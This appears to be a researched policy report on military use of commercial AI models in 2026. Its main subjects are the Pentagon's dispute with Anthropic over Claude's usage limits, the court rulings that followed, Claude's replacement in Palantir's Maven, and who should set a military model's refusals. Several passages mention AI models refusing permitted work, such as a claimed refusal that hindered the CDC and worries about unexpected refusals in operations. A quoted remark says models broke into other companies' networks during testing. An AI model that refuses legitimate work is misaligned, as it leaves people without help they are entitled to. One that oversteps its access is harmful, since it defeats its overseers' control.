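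The Israeli military has meanwhile become less dependent on Microsoft. Globes reported estimates that defense units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which won a large Israeli government cloud contract called Nimbus in 2021. Those companies are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel service on their own. If so, Microsoft's cutoff may have helped push the military toward suppliers that are less able to cut it off. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

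### Llama in Chinese military research

Meta publishes Llama's weights, so it had no service to cut off. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use, which they had described in a paper that June. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could help process intelligence and support operational decisions. It is unclear whether Chinese forces ever used it outside research.

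Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated its acceptable use policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was spending on its own AI. Within days, Meta made an exception to the policy for American defense users.

Suing the researchers over the license would have been difficult in China and would not have removed their copy of the model. Meta could stop publishing the weights of future models, but that would also affect everyone who followed the rules. The public learned of the project mainly because the researchers had published a paper about it. If they had kept it secret, Meta would probably not have known.

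### How many breaches did companies find and stop?

The table includes OpenAI's models in Israel as a separate case, because OpenAI and Microsoft responded differently.

| Case | How the use came to light | What the company did | Did it cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the Maduro operation | Anonymous sources told reporters | Anthropic reportedly asked Palantir about it, then told the Pentagon it had no objection | No |
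| Claude for domestic surveillance | Contractors asked permission | Anthropic declined to make an exception | No, it refused permission in advance |
| Claude in the Iran strikes | Reporters | Amodei said he did not know Claude's role but saw no breach | No |
| OpenAI's models in Israel | Reporters | OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military | No |
| Azure and Unit 8200 | Reporters, with sources outside Microsoft | Microsoft held two reviews | Yes, for some services |
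| Llama in China | The researchers' paper, then reporters | Meta called the use unauthorized | No, it had no means to |

None of these companies is known to have discovered a breach through its own monitoring. Only the Unit 8200 and Llama cases involved a use that the company treated as a violation after it had happened, and only the Unit 8200 case led to a cutoff. Unlike the labs, Microsoft ran the servers, had a direct contract with the customer and could act without another company's help.

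These cases cannot show how often monitoring works, because there are too few of them and a company that finds a breach and settles it privately may never announce it. They do show how much companies have relied on outsiders for information. In the one case where an integrator reportedly passed on a concern, Palantir told the Pentagon about Anthropic's question. None of the accounts describes an integrator warning a lab about what a military customer was doing.

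## What happened when the Pentagon rejected a lab's limits?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two different laws and gave its staff and contractors 180 days to remove Claude. One court struck down the exclusion under the older law, but another upheld the exclusion under the newer one, so the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its systems. Palantir's Maven software now runs on other companies' models, but accounts differ by months on when it stopped using Claude.

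### From the ultimatum to the removal order

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the undisputed account in the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he threatened one of two penalties if Anthropic refused. The Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The first penalty treated Claude as a danger, even though the second assumed that the government needed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and did not call it unsafe or insecure.

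Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei wrote in a public statement that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In private he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

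The paperwork came afterward. Emil Michael's memorandum justifying the designation is dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced on March 5 that the designation was "effective immediately". Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination under the newer law until March 19, ten days after it sued.

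The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates this order March 6, but the California court dates the memorandum March 5. Either way, the deadline fell at the start of September.

Civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on February 27. In an internal message, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor), so the department was also removing Claude from other companies' products.

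### What did contractors have to do?

Contractors faced several overlapping instructions, and the broadest, Hegseth's post, had the weakest legal basis. Taken literally, it required Palantir to end all its dealings with Anthropic, including any unrelated to the government. AWS, which sells Claude to businesses around the world and owns part of Anthropic, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

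The designation under the older law was much narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying products, as a contractor or subcontractor, for purchases involving national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work, commanding forces and operating weapons. The chief information officer's memorandum went further, covering all Pentagon systems and networks. Under it, officials also had to apply the prohibition to all contracts with defense companies and write it into current and future ones.

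Justice Department lawyers later narrowed the orders in court, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. They conceded that the designation under the older law would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project, and that contractors could use Claude for other customers. Contractors could also use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, they said, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

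For Palantir, this would mean that it could not use Claude to answer analysts' questions inside Maven if Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the project. Palantir could still have its programmers use Claude to write code for Maven, and could still offer Claude to a bank. The condition about formal subcontractors left a possible gap, because an integrator can get a model from a cloud provider's catalog without signing a subcontract with the lab. The removal memorandum had no obvious gap of that kind, because it concerned the products on the Pentagon's systems.

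Many companies had acted before these clarifications. Within days of Hegseth's post, ten defense companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped relying on Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A partner at the firm explained that most of its companies had large defense contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly.

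The effects also reached contractors with no military work. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on products already built partly with Claude's help. A contractor could quickly remove Claude from a menu of models, but it might have no record of which parts of its software Claude had helped write.

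Anthropic estimated that the orders, if fully enforced, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic made this estimate while seeking a court's protection, but the government did not rebut it.

The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial activity. It still declined to accept a court order against the ban, and Hegseth never withdrew the post. A contractor that read the post in early March risked losing its Pentagon business if it misjudged what the law allowed. The threat could therefore drive customers away from Anthropic even though it was unlawful.

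### The older law: 10 U.S.C. 3252

Congress wrote the first of the two laws, Section 3252, in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry would let counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. It covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce" an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it.

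To act this quickly, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which measures he considered. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

Judge Rita Lin of the California court temporarily blocked the designation on March 26, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts, and that arguing openly over a contract is not one. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures before declaring them unavailable. His letters to Congress did not discuss any. Michael had written the risk assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but he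 did not say the Pentagon had changed the regulation.

The most obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon answered that its ordinary purchasing powers were inadequate when Anthropic was a subcontractor. This was a real problem on Maven, where the Pentagon had a contract with Palantir but none with Anthropic to cancel. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suspended or banned companies. Those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, so they might not cover every model a contractor buys. But the Pentagon could have asked Palantir to use a different model.

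Lin also found two constitutional violations. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without recording a security concern. The Pentagon first threatened a designation after the dispute became public. Hegseth's post also complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

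The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract permitted. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the orders even by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27.

The orders also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because Anthropic had no chance to respond before they took effect. Lin pointed out that the D.C. Circuit had required advance notice even when the government designated foreign terrorist organizations, unless it could show why notice would be harmful.

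Anthropic lost one significant claim. Lin found it had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority with the government-wide ban, although she stopped agencies from carrying it out. She also left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The newer law: 41 U.S.C. 4713

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, Lawfare explained, which is why two courts reviewed the same dispute. Section 4713 is also worded more broadly than section 3252, covering the risk that "any person", rather than "an adversary", may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

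Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend this designation while the case continued, arguing that the government contradicted itself by barring other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for six months. The court refused on April 8. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during a war. The designation under section 4713 therefore stayed in force, even though Lin had blocked the one under section 3252 two weeks earlier.

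At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed and called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

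The judges split the same way on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that integrating Claude into its systems, "by the Department or its contractors", was a risk under the 2018 law. The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

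That concern is about what Anthropic might train into a later version of Claude, because its contract limits could not shut down a copy already in use.

In her dissent, Henderson read the 2018 law as not covering a company that openly enforces the limits in its contract. The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the law's definition, which is the opposite of her position and probably due to a missing "not".

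Both readings have some support in the text. Congress used wider language in 2018 than in 2010, and the majority could reasonably give that change some effect. But courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Here "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which suggests that it also means something underhanded. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

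The wider reading matters to integrators and cloud providers as well as labs, because many of them reserve the right to suspend a customer who breaks their rules. If openly enforcing such a term can count as manipulating a product, a company may have to weigh the risk of exclusion whenever it negotiates one. CCIA, the trade group that backed Anthropic, warned that the decision had increased contractors' uncertainty.

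In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the outside parties who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included retired senior officers, former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The only person listed in support of the Pentagon was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

### Where the rulings left everyone

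The courts interpreted different statutes, so a ruling on one designation did not settle the other. But they reached opposite conclusions on retaliation from largely the same events. Lin treated Hegseth's posts and the timing as evidence of punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's security rationale for the designation it was reviewing.

| Order | What it meant for contractors | Result |
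|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Civilian agencies stopped using Claude, including through contractors | Lin barred agencies from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | No commercial activity with Anthropic at all | Lin struck down the ban, which the government conceded had no statutory basis |
| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | No Anthropic products in purchases for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
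| Section 4713 designation, March 3 | No Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1 |

Anthropic's victory in California made almost no practical difference to Palantir's work on Maven, because the surviving designation was enough to keep Claude out. The victory mattered more to companies that sold Claude-based software to civilian agencies, or that worked with the Pentagon and did unrelated business with Anthropic.

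On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but a rehearing is plausible because the panel was split and its reading of a little-tested law is disputed.

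The government had meanwhile appealed Lin's temporary order from March to another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Replacing Claude in Maven

None of these rulings required the Pentagon to keep Claude, and Lin's March order specifically allowed it to change suppliers. How quickly it could switch depended on which other models could run on its classified networks.

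Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that the department would need more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department was pursuing several language models as replacements. The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, SpaceX and others for classified networks followed on May 1, and Maven's users were working with ChatGPT and Grok by September.

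Officials and insiders disagree about when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish article relaying a BBC report, describes Claude as still in Maven after the deadline. The BBC's sources, most of them anonymous, were former Pentagon officials and contractors who had worked on the department's AI projects.

| Who | When they spoke | What they said about Claude |
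|---|---|---|
| Cameron Stanley | March 17 | More than a month before the transition could start |
| Emil Michael | September | Maven and other Palantir work had moved off Claude months earlier; the rest of the classified work would follow by the end of September |
| The BBC's sources | By October | Still in use until late September, including for operations against Iran |
| A Pentagon official | October 5 | The department had stopped using Anthropic's products |

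Michael had argued for the switch, so he had a reason to present it as quick and complete. But as a senior official, he was in a good position to know whether it was. Some of the BBC's sources had left the department, and their information may have been out of date or limited to one unit.

The accounts could also both be roughly right. Palantir might have made ChatGPT the standard model on Maven's main installation while a command involved in the war kept Claude for tasks on which ChatGPT had not yet been tested. Michael could then have described Maven as moved while an analyst at that command still used Claude every day. His statement that "all" of the Maven work had moved would still not be fully accurate, but this would explain why informed people disagreed. Nobody has publicly explained the delay between the deadline and October 5.

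Even on the slowest account, Palantir replaced the language model in the Pentagon's main targeting system within about seven months, during a war and without Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare applied only to Claude, so once Claude was gone, the terms that mattered were those of the new model's supplier. A lab that sells through an integrator can therefore lose its influence over a military product even when the product keeps the same name, users and map.

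Palantir could do this only if the Pentagon wanted the change, other labs accepted the Pentagon's terms, and their models were approved for classified networks. It could do little about any of these conditions on its own. The Pentagon kept using Claude for operations in Iran until a replacement was ready. The restrictions it had rejected presumably still applied, since the Pentagon and Anthropic never announced a new agreement.

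The next switch may be quicker because Maven's users now have models from at least two labs, and Palantir could shift work from one to the other if either lab objected. Each lab therefore has less bargaining power than Anthropic had when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks.

### Could anyone check that Claude was gone?

Outsiders still cannot establish whether Claude left Maven in the spring, in the summer or at the end of September, even though a ban on a whole model should be among the easiest rules to check. An inspector only has to find out whether the model is there, without reading anyone's prompts or judging their purpose. The Pentagon also had far more power to check than a lab would have, because it owned or controlled many of the systems, could give its staff orders, and could demand answers from its contractors.

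Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as removal. Palantir's administrators could hide Claude from Maven's menus but leave the model's files on a server as a backup. Analysts would have stopped using Claude, but the department would not have met the memorandum's requirement to remove it from "all" its systems. Another team might also have connected a separate program to the same copy. Someone with access would have to check each air-gapped network, and a central office would have to rely on their reports.

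Server records would settle most of the disagreement about Maven. They could show when each installation last sent a request to Claude and whether the files were still there. Palantir, the cloud provider and the Pentagon probably hold those records, but none has published any. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, so it could not readily confirm that the use had ended. It might have gotten a rough idea from its invoices, depending on how Palantir paid. Anthropic declined to comment on the BBC's report.

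Claude's use in building other software is even harder to detect, because code that Claude helped write looks like any other code. Contractors supply the government with products they built partly with Anthropic's technology, and the Justice Department took the position in March that the section 3252 designation did not forbid this. To enforce a separate ban, the Pentagon would have to rely almost entirely on what contractors told it.

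The government kept dealing with Anthropic while Pentagon staff were under orders to remove its products. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model, and White House officials discussed working with the company. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos around that time. Lin did not say whether the agency had an exemption, and the government did not explain to her why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

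## Who should decide what a military's model will refuse?

Replacing Claude freed the Pentagon from Anthropic's limits, but every lab trains its model to decline some requests. Somebody still has to decide whether a military's model will help an analyst choose a bridge to bomb, or work out where the owners of 200,000 phones live. The Pentagon and its supporters think the government should decide. Anthropic thinks a lab should be able to keep a few limits. Others want Congress to set the limits, or independent testers to judge what the models can be trusted to do.

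### The government's case

If an air strike kills the wrong people, Congress can question the defense secretary, a military court can try the officer who ordered it, and voters can replace the president. None of them has comparable power over the head of an AI lab. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues on these grounds that officials should define the terms of war. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

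The America First Policy Institute, where Thayer works, made a related argument in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. By his summary, a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. If a planning team has two hours to delay an enemy brigade and its model declines to compare the bridges, the team loses the same amount of time whether the lab trained that refusal out of malice or principle.

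President Trump turned much of this into policy on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. The rule therefore also covers a lab that sells through Palantir. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year.

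The memorandum does not mention refusals. If a lab openly delivers a model that declines certain requests, and the government tests and accepts it, the lab arguably hasn't prevented anything without approval. A safety classifier that the lab could tighten during an operation is harder to reconcile with the memorandum. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over such classifiers in its classified work, and it is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has asked it to give up that discretion.

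The best reply to Thayer is that accountability depends on someone finding out what the military has done. An analyst's requests are classified, so voters cannot judge them, and the government's own lawyers usually decide whether a project is legal. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that ban would not stop a unit from profiling phone owners with records it had legally bought.

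*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may be used for. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, agrees that commanders should be responsible for how they use AI, and points out that the Biden administration's policy also held them responsible. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply that principle, because in his view it has spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no constraints.

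"Veto" is also a strong word for a limit on one product. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons left the Pentagon free to build them with another company's model. The word fits better when the Pentagon has no other model to use, as was nearly true on its classified networks before 2026, or when a limit is so vague that a commander cannot tell in advance whether it applies.

Even some of the Pentagon's supporters seem to think it might have accepted limits from a more tactful supplier. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, says somebody could probably have gotten "something equivalent to those policies" by raising them the right way. He still thinks the Pentagon won, because it made the chain of command, not a company, responsible for the use of force.

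### The lab's case

Anthropic asked for less than Thayer's description suggests. In his February statement, Amodei said that choosing contractors that share the department's vision was its "prerogative", and that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He defended two standing exceptions. He argued for the one on weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, and for the one on surveillance mainly on the grounds that the law lags behind AI.

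The lab's case on reliability resembles any manufacturer's. If an engine maker knows that its engine fails above a certain temperature, most people would expect it to warn customers, and many would expect it to refuse to sell the engine for use in hotter conditions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that puts "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, adds that labs know their systems in more detail than governments do and are often the quickest to add safeguards.

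But a lab knows much less about how its model performs in the field. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, so the people who tested and used Claude there may have known more than Anthropic did about how it handled targeting questions.

A lab also has a financial interest in the answer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the labs' risk forecasts for the Pentagon a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes" when lives are at stake. She cited recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and questioned whether such companies were fit to help build the guardrails. Her argument applies whether a lab calls a use safe or too dangerous.

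The surveillance exception needs a different defense, because knowing how a model works does not qualify anyone to say how much privacy Americans should have. Amodei in effect argues for changing the law, with the lab's ban as a stopgap. He noted that the government's purchase of personal records had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. A critic could answer that Congress has had years to ban these purchases without doing so, and that a company should not impose a rule that legislators have declined to pass.

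Such a stopgap is also fragile. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024 and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, both without a vote by anyone outside the company. The Internet Governance Project also worries that a lab that holds to a limit can lose the work to a competitor that does not. It wants laws that protect companies from retaliation when they push back against unreasonable demands.

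The same group criticizes enforcing limits through the model itself. It says Anthropic made Claude refuse to handle the word "pathogen", which hindered the CDC. The court's account of the CDC's problem does not identify the prompts, so the group's claim about that word may be a guess or a simplification. But a trained refusal depends on what the model can infer from a few lines of text, which is often not enough to distinguish a public health researcher from someone planning an attack. The group therefore considers the Pentagon's worry about unexpected refusals legitimate, although it calls the supply chain designation excessive.

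A group could back Anthropic in court without believing that labs should set limits on war. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed for four technology trade groups, mostly objects to the penalty and the procedure. It argues that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding, and that technology companies will now reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. Its only argument that comes close to the question of refusals is that Claude is an "expressive product" and the government should not compel Anthropic to alter it. If a court accepted that view, an order to train a refusal out of a model could raise a free speech problem. The retired officers and the OpenAI and Google employees who also backed Anthropic may have been opposing the punishment more than defending a lab's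 right to set the rules.

### Should Congress set the limits?

Nguyen thinks the decision belongs with Congress, which can turn a disputed promise into a legal guarantee. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and legislators answer to voters. They can also settle questions that better technology won't resolve. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), people should keep certain command decisions however good AI becomes at making them.

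Six Senate bills had addressed military AI by summer 2026. The table is based on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares them.

| Bill | Senators | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons and military AI, with exemptions for some weapons judged safer than the alternatives |
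| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | A designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with a realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on AI in nuclear launches, in certain domestic surveillance and in lethal force without human judgment; the last can be waived |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audits of high-consequence uses, and extra human review of uncertain outputs |
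| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Records of targeting decisions, and commanders who understand the system's context |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and judgment of military staff |

The most likely route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal year 2027 that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority agreed to include this language in the base text. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text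 would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Just Security considers the Senate committee's bans stronger than Slotkin's because they allow no waiver. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets the deputy secretary waive its review process for an urgent military need. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the Senate text does not directly address that waiver power, so it is unclear whether the power would survive. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, according to the Arms Control Association, even though surveillance was half of the dispute with Anthropic.

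The House version prescribes less but covers more of what a language model does. It would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and extend it to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. A model that compares three bridges for an analyst fits that description, even though it doesn't fire a weapon. Most of the Senate bills focus on the final decision to strike, and Just Security warns that they barely address how AI shapes the list of targets beforehand.

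The House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stalled, MeriTalk reported. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate bill that still had only committee approval. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged legislators to include robust guardrails in the final act. The two chambers normally negotiate a compromise and pass it in December or January, so any of these provisions could still change or disappear.

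The provisions that Just Security describes might not settle who controls refusals, even if all of them became law. They restrict what the Pentagon may do with AI and set requirements for testing and supervision. They do not appear to require models to refuse forbidden requests, nor do they appear to stop labs from training models to refuse permitted ones. An analyst could therefore break the law using a model that answered every question, or be refused help with work that Congress had allowed.

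Legislation also has trouble keeping up with new models. Last year's defense act gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Labs release new models many times a year. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write detailed rules that expire after one or two years, which would force it to revisit them. Expiration dates would help remove obsolete rules, but they would also let a future Congress end a surveillance ban by doing nothing.

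### What could independent testers decide?

Khlaaf would prefer independent assessments to the labs' own claims. Testing suits the weapons dispute because reliability can partly be measured. In early tests, for instance, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Those figures are for an old computer-vision system, but this kind of evidence could replace arguments between labs and generals.

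Slotkin's bill would make such evidence a legal condition for waiving its ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the ban only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. The early version of Maven would have failed the error-rate requirement.

But someone has to choose the test. A system might match human operators in an empty desert and do much worse in a city, which is why Schiff's bill calls for tests with realistic civilians. Language models are even harder to score, because small changes to the questions can greatly change how often they refuse. Testers also cannot say how many mistaken strikes are acceptable, or whether the government should profile 200,000 phone owners if the model does it accurately. They could tell Congress or the Pentagon what a model is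 likely to get wrong and let them make those choices.

The testers' independence is also a problem. The team that must assess the Pentagon's models under last year's act reports to the Pentagon's own AI office. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, which includes Maven but might exclude a powerful tool built for one small unit. The Senate committee would give much of the testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Trump's memorandum also moves testing of frontier models toward the national security agencies. Under Biden, a civilian standards body handled this testing, which was voluntary.

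### Would replaceable models solve the problem?

An engineering proposal tries to avoid the argument with labs by making no single lab essential. Wei and Shu want states to keep what they call decision sovereignty, meaning control over six things:

- which kinds of output may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- when to change or keep a version
- which requests the system refuses
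- the logs
- final approval of any action

Commercial models would supply analysis inside a structure that the state owns.

In such a system, the bridge question would go first to software that the state controls. The software would choose a model and convert its answer into a standard format, so that no later step depended on one lab's product. If the model refused, the software could send the question to a second model or to a human planner. The software would then check the answer against the state's own rules and pass it to an officer, who could reject it. The log would show which models received the question, which version answered and what the officer did. Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask beforehand whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

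The Pentagon has already adopted parts of this approach. Hegseth ordered program managers to require documented interfaces, and Trump's memorandum calls for models from multiple suppliers. Maven may have used two labs' models at once during the Iran war. Just Security cites a sworn declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief said a government version of Grok contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

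Replaceability would make it much harder for one lab to hold up an operation. Wei and Shu assign the separate decision of what the system should refuse to "the state" without saying who within the state would make it. A unit commander, the defense secretary and Congress might write very different rules for the phone records.

The proposal could also weaken useful refusals. For example, the first model might decline to rank the bridges because two reports disagree about whether refugees are crossing one of them, while the second ranks them without comment. If the software treats every refusal as a fault to work around, the officer will see only the second answer. Over time, the system would rely more on whichever model refused least. Wei and Shu's logs and human checks would reduce this danger if officers saw the first model's reason before they decided, but the software's designers would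 have to choose to show it.

Switching suppliers does not help if every lab trains its model to refuse the same thing. The state would then have to retrain an open-weight model, assign the work to people, or persuade a lab to change its training. Wei and Shu acknowledge that ending commercial dependence entirely may be unrealistic.

For people who want firmer limits, a state-owned layer has the advantage that its rules would stay in place when the military changed models. Anthropic's surveillance ban stopped affecting Maven once Claude was gone. A rule against bulk searches of Americans' locations, written into the software that handles every request, would apply to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok alike. But whoever controlled that software could also delete the rule, so Congress would need a way to check that it was still there.

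### Where does the integrator's judgment fit?

In Maven, Palantir owns much of the software that Wei and Shu want the state to own. Making models replaceable could therefore make the Pentagon less dependent on labs but no less dependent on Palantir, and perhaps more.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has described this position mainly in technical terms. He told CNBC in March that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably be integrated with other language models later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). He did not say that Palantir should decide which requests those models refuse.

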